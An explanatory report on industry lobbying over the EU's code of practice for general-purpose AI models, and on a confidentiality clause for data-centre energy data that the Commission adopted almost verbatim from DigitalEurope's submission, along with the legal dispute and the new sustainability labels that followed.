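There is a reasonable case for separate workshops for providers. Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver, two of the chairs, argued that providers are "uniquely placed to address" some of the risks. Drafters have to ask the people who run the models whether a safety test is feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Act had not required the AI Office to include civil society. Neither argument explains why the other participants never received the minutes of the provider workshops, which sources said the AI Office had promised them.

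### What the companies and the US government asked for

In a confidential paper from early 2025, Meta called the second draft of the code "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google and Microsoft sent papers to member states arguing that the requirements "go beyond the scope of the AI Act". This is partly a legal argument, and a serious one. The code exists to help providers meet duties in the Act, so its drafters had no authority to add new ones.

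The claim about innovation is harder to assess. According to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, said earlier in 2025 that Europe's key problem was its fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation. Mistral AI was one of the companies invited to the provider workshops.

The US government's Mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission objecting to the code, Kroet (2025) reported on 30 April. Bloomberg had reported that the Mission called the code excessively burdensome and urged the EU to pause the AI Act's implementation. The letter became public after the third draft appeared, so it probably does not explain that draft's concessions, though it may have affected the final negotiations.

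### One provision from draft to draft

The change in the code that most clearly matches a company's request concerns discrimination. The code lists the "systemic risks" that providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce, and the list at first included large-scale discrimination.

| Version | Treatment of large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Listed as a systemic risk |
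| Second draft, December 2024 | Listed as a systemic risk, limited to illegal discrimination; a weaker category of additional risks appears beside the list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Moved to "other types of risk for potential consideration" |
| Final code, July 2025 | Not among the four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess; signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights |

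The Google and Microsoft papers asked the drafters, in identical words, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional category. The third draft made that change, so providers would have to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 objected that the providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

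The identical wording is strong evidence that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common text, but it does not show why the drafters agreed with them. No published document records the drafters' reasons. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker systems can also discriminate, so the drafters could have reached the companies' position from that definition alone. The definition also mentions effects on fundamental rights, so they could equally have kept discrimination on the list. It is unclear whether the workshops made any difference here, because the papers went to national governments, which had their own channels to the Commission.

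The copyright measures changed in a similar way. Google and Microsoft argued that the early drafts would "reverse the burden of proof" by making providers demonstrate that they had complied. In the third draft, a duty to check the copyright status of datasets obtained from others became "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". A ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright became reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), the final code kept five copyright measures, including one on respecting rightsholders' opt-outs when crawling the web.

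The Commission did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl before they published. In July, EU officials denied that industry pressure had watered down the code, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. The third draft was weaker than the second on discrimination and copyright, so the denial is plausible only if it means that industry pressure did not cause the changes.

### The Commission's consultants

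The two groups also questioned the independence of the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. The Commission had hired the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while it was working on the code. Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying corporate members.

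*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were due to take the matter to the European Ombudsman on 4 June 2025. This complaint is separate from the one about the standards. EU financial rules require the Commission to reject contractors whose conflicting interests could affect their independence.

Insiders said that the consultants prepared meetings, handled communications, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Someone who summarises hundreds of comments can affect which ones the drafters notice, but the investigators did not report a case in which a summary favoured a client. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told them that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He thought the ties were legal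 but could be a political problem, and wanted to know whether the consultants had declared them. Wavestone would not discuss its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two firms did not reply.

### Who signed

A day after the Commission published the code, Meta, Google and OpenAI were still undecided, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. Google and OpenAI then signed, as did Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused on 18 July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had made much the same objection to the second draft.

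Meta's refusal to sign shows that the companies did not get everything they wanted. It also shows that they had leverage that did not depend on workshops or consultants, because a voluntary code is of little use if the main providers stay out. Both sides knew this during the drafting. One civil society participant expected the drafters to concede "enough to get them to sign".

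## April 2026: the secrecy clause on data centres

On 17 April 2026 Schmidt and Joyner reported that the Commission had put a secrecy clause proposed by Microsoft and DigitalEurope into EU law almost word for word. The clause is in a delegated regulation of March 2024, a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopted under the Energy Efficiency Directive, not the AI Act. The case matters here because anyone can compare the proposed text with the law, whereas the documents on the code of practice show only that a change matched a request.

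Article 12 of the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires member states to make data centres publish information on their energy performance, except where EU or national law protects it as a business secret or as confidential. It also requires the Commission to set up a European database, open to the public only "on an aggregated level". The delegated regulation lists what operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report to that database.

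### The draft, the submissions and the law

The consultation began with the European Commission's draft of 11 December 2023, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... on the first phase of the establishment* (2023). Under the draft, the Commission would have published totals for each country and for the EU. There was no confidentiality clause, so the general rules on access to documents would have applied to a request for a single data centre's figures.

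In its reply of 15 January, DigitalEurope (2024) worried that the Commission might have to release stored data after "access requests from competitors and NGOs", and proposed a new paragraph in Article 5 and a recital to justify it. Microsoft proposed identical amendments, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, which presents joint research with Corporate Europe Observatory. Two months later the Commission adopted the final text as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024).

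| Version | Article 5 | Recital |
|---|---|---|
| Commission draft, December 2023 | Data "shall be made public in an aggregated manner" | None on confidentiality |
| DigitalEurope's proposal, January 2024 | "shall keep confidential all information and key performance indicators communicated to the database" | "necessary to introduce measures to ensure" confidentiality |
| Adopted regulation, March 2024 | "shall keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres" | "necessary to ensure" confidentiality |

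The adopted wording is in Article 5(5) and recital 12. The clause's second sentence, which classes the data as "affecting the commercial interests of operators and owners of data centres", matches DigitalEurope's proposal and cites the same two exceptions in EU access law. DigitalEurope had given the directive the wrong number (2023/1719 instead of 2023/1791), and the Commission corrected it.

The Commission did not accept all of DigitalEurope's requests. DigitalEurope wanted it to erase all reported data within two years, but the final text has no such rule. The Commission also kept the requirement to report the floor area of computer rooms, which DigitalEurope had asked it to drop. Two of the association's members, Danfoss and Siemens, had dissented from that request. DigitalEurope also wanted the secrecy clause to cover the sustainability indicators that the Commission calculates from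 the reports. The adopted clause omits them, although another paragraph provides for publishing them only as totals.

The match is strong evidence of where the clause came from, but it does not show who wrote it first. Microsoft belongs to DigitalEurope. According to *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of the Guardian's version of the story, Microsoft also belongs to Video Games Europe, a third group that lobbied for the change. Critics call the clause the "Microsoft amendment", but the documents do not show that Microsoft itself wrote it.

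Schmidt and Joyner also link Microsoft to a December 2025 Commission proposal to speed up environmental assessments, which would limit consultation of local communities to 90 days. A document they obtained shows that Microsoft met an EU official in October 2025 and called for "capping deadlines". This evidence is much weaker, because the proposal was part of a wider effort to cut red tape for business and the reporters cite no matching text.

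### What stays secret

Operators must report each site's location, floor area and total energy consumption, including the energy from back-up generators. They also report water use, renewable energy and the reuse of waste heat. The public sees only national and EU totals, so people living near a planned extension can't use the database to find out how much water the existing site uses.

The Commission applied the clause strictly. In early 2025 a senior official reminded national authorities by email that they had to keep all data on individual data centres confidential. The official said the Commission had received several requests from the media and the public and that "all these requests have been so far refused", according to the Irish Examiner. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the German association Bitkom also invoked the EU rules when they asked Germany to treat such data as business secrets,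 according to research by LobbyControl and the campaign group Campact cited by AlgorithmWatch.

Deleting the secrecy clause would open up a database with large gaps, because most data centres required to report have not done so. About 770 had reported by April 2026, or 36 per cent of those that should have, which implies a total of roughly 2,100 subject to the requirement. The Commission considered only 80 per cent of the reported data accurate and reliable.

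### Who did the work

Investigate Europe led and coordinated the investigation. In *Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box* (Jahangir, 2026), Schmidt said that a tip-off had pointed him to the industry's consultation submissions. He and Joyner compared them with the law, consulted ten legal scholars, obtained the official's email and put the findings to the Commission and the companies.

Corporate Europe Observatory and AlgorithmWatch describe the comparison of texts as their own research, which Investigate Europe also published. Investigate Europe's April article quotes Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory but does not credit either group with the comparison. Its May follow-up, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026), names Corporate Europe Observatory among the partners that revealed the match. It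 is unclear who noticed the match first, so the three organisations should share the credit. The legal interviews and the email are Investigate Europe's contribution. Media partners published the story in nine countries, and the Guardian's version added the role of Video Games Europe and the official's remark about refused requests.

### The legal dispute

The Aarhus Convention, a treaty that binds the EU, gives the public a right to environmental information held by public authorities. Authorities may withhold it to protect commercial confidentiality, but they must interpret that exception narrowly and weigh the public interest in disclosure. The ten scholars told Investigate Europe that a blanket clause could violate the convention and the EU's own transparency rules.

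Three of them spoke on the record. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, could not recall a comparable case in two decades. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, called the clause "clearly in violation". Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam said authorities should decide case by case which data deserve protection.

The two exceptions cited in the clause support Irion's point, since both require authorities to consider the public interest. One could read the clause as establishing only that disclosure would affect commercial interests, in which case authorities would still have to consider the public interest. But the official told authorities by email to keep everything confidential, and the Commission had refused every request. A delegated regulation also ranks below the laws that Parliament and the Council adopt,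 so the Commission cannot use one to remove a test those laws contain.

The convention is stricter about information on emissions, which authorities may not keep secret on commercial grounds. Fuel burned in a site's back-up generators is closely tied to emissions. Grid electricity causes emissions at a power station elsewhere, so it is less certain that the stricter rule covers a site's total consumption.

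The industry does have secrets to protect. DigitalEurope argued that competitors could work out a cloud company's hardware and services from the number of server racks, especially when combined with other figures. It also warned that data on power use and traffic could help attackers choose targets. Béla Waldhauser, spokesperson for the alliance of the German internet industry association eco, said that disclosing business secrets and data traffic would not improve energy efficiency (eco, 2024).

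These arguments are more convincing for figures on racks and traffic than for a site's annual water use. DigitalEurope's submission included a narrower option, in which the regulation would have specified which data should stay private. It cited a draft study from the Commission's preparatory work that recommended keeping figures on data storage, processing and traffic private. The Commission could have protected those figures and released the rest.

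The Commission's best legal argument is that Parliament and the Council themselves chose a database that publishes only totals. Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024), a legal commentary written before the controversy, found confidentiality safeguards in both the directive and the regulation. But the directive protects specific categories of information, while recital 12 extends secrecy to all site-level data. Choosing to publish only totals also does not settle whether someone may request the figures for a single site.

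### How the Commission and the companies answered

The Commission told Investigate Europe that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal, but would not comment on the record. An EU official said anonymously that the Commission had analysed the feedback and "adopted a text reflecting it, as per usual practice". The claim about confidentiality is partly right. The Commission had never planned to publish figures for individual sites in the database, but its December draft did not rule out access requests.

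Sources close to the matter said the Commission also feared that operators would stop reporting if it published their data. Schmidt objected that reporting is compulsory, and said national authorities had told him of very few cases in which they had enforced the requirement. A regulator that cannot make companies report has some reason to avoid upsetting them, but secrecy had not produced good compliance either.

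The Dutch authorities published the reports they received, which provides a partial test of how operators respond to publication. Christiaan van Veen of the Dutch consultancy Leitmotiv, which wants a moratorium on large new data centres, told Jahangir that the authorities had received 104 reports for 2024. Leitmotiv estimated that about 160 sites had to report, which would make the Dutch reporting rate higher than the EU's 36 per cent. But many operators withheld essential figures, and the reported electricity use was about a fifth of the national statistics office's estimate. One year of Dutch data also cannot show how operators would respond to publication across the EU.

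Microsoft said it supported greater transparency and was taking further steps towards openness "while protecting confidential business information". It did not explain why protecting that information required keeping every reported figure secret. DigitalEurope did not reply, and Video Games Europe declined to comment.

### The demand to delete the clause

On 19 May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament wrote to Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, asking for the clause to be deleted. They also asked whether the Commission had ever analysed its legality. In an accompanying email they called the clause "unlawful", relying on the scholars Investigate Europe had interviewed. David Cormand, a French Green, told Pacheco that it was one thing for Microsoft to defend its interests and quite another for the Commission to adopt its demands almost verbatim (*MEPs accuse EU of copy-pasting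 Microsoft lobbying into data centre law*, 2026).

Pollet (2026) called the signatories a "Greens-heavy coalition" in *EU lawmakers push to scrap Microsoft-backed energy secrecy rule for data centers*. They made up about 5 per cent of Parliament, which can block a delegated regulation only with a majority of all its members. By the end of May the Commission had told Schmidt only that it would not comment before early June.

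### What the Commission changed

The European Commission was already revising the regulation when the story appeared. Its draft of 26 March 2026, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), would give each reporting data centre a public sustainability label. The draft kept the secrecy clause but exempted information on the label "in the form in which it appears on the label". This exemption predates the story, so the reporting did not prompt it. The draft also dropped the data traffic indicators, which DigitalEurope had opposed in 2024. The Commission said that the label would not use them and that some operators had difficulty reporting them.

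The Commission had planned to present the label on 3 June but postponed it during a dispute over nuclear power, according to Giordano and Pollet's *EU delays data center sustainability label after heavy criticism* (2026). It published a revised draft on 2 July. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) summarises the main changes, including those on nuclear energy and the measurement of water and power, but mentions none to confidentiality. The clause therefore probably survives in the regulation that the Commission adopted on 21 September, which Parliament and the Council then had two months to examine.

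The first labels are due by 15 August 2027. According to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*, they will grade sites from A to G on total energy use relative to the energy that the computing equipment uses, and on litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. They will also show each site's location and size category.

Neither ratio shows a site's total consumption. A data centre whose equipment draws 100 megawatts all year could use almost 88 million litres of water and still get an A for water. The labels will help customers compare efficiency, but they will be less useful to a town that wants to know how much of its water a site takes.

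In a July filing in Germany's lobbying register, Microsoft proposed giving the best water grade to sites that use less than 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour, but the Commission kept the limit at 0.1. The technology trade association CCIA also criticised the scheme on the day of its adoption, in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026). The Commission is now consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December and plans a proposal for the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

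Investigate Europe returned to data centres on 30 October 2026 with a five-month investigation into the exploitation of workers who build them.
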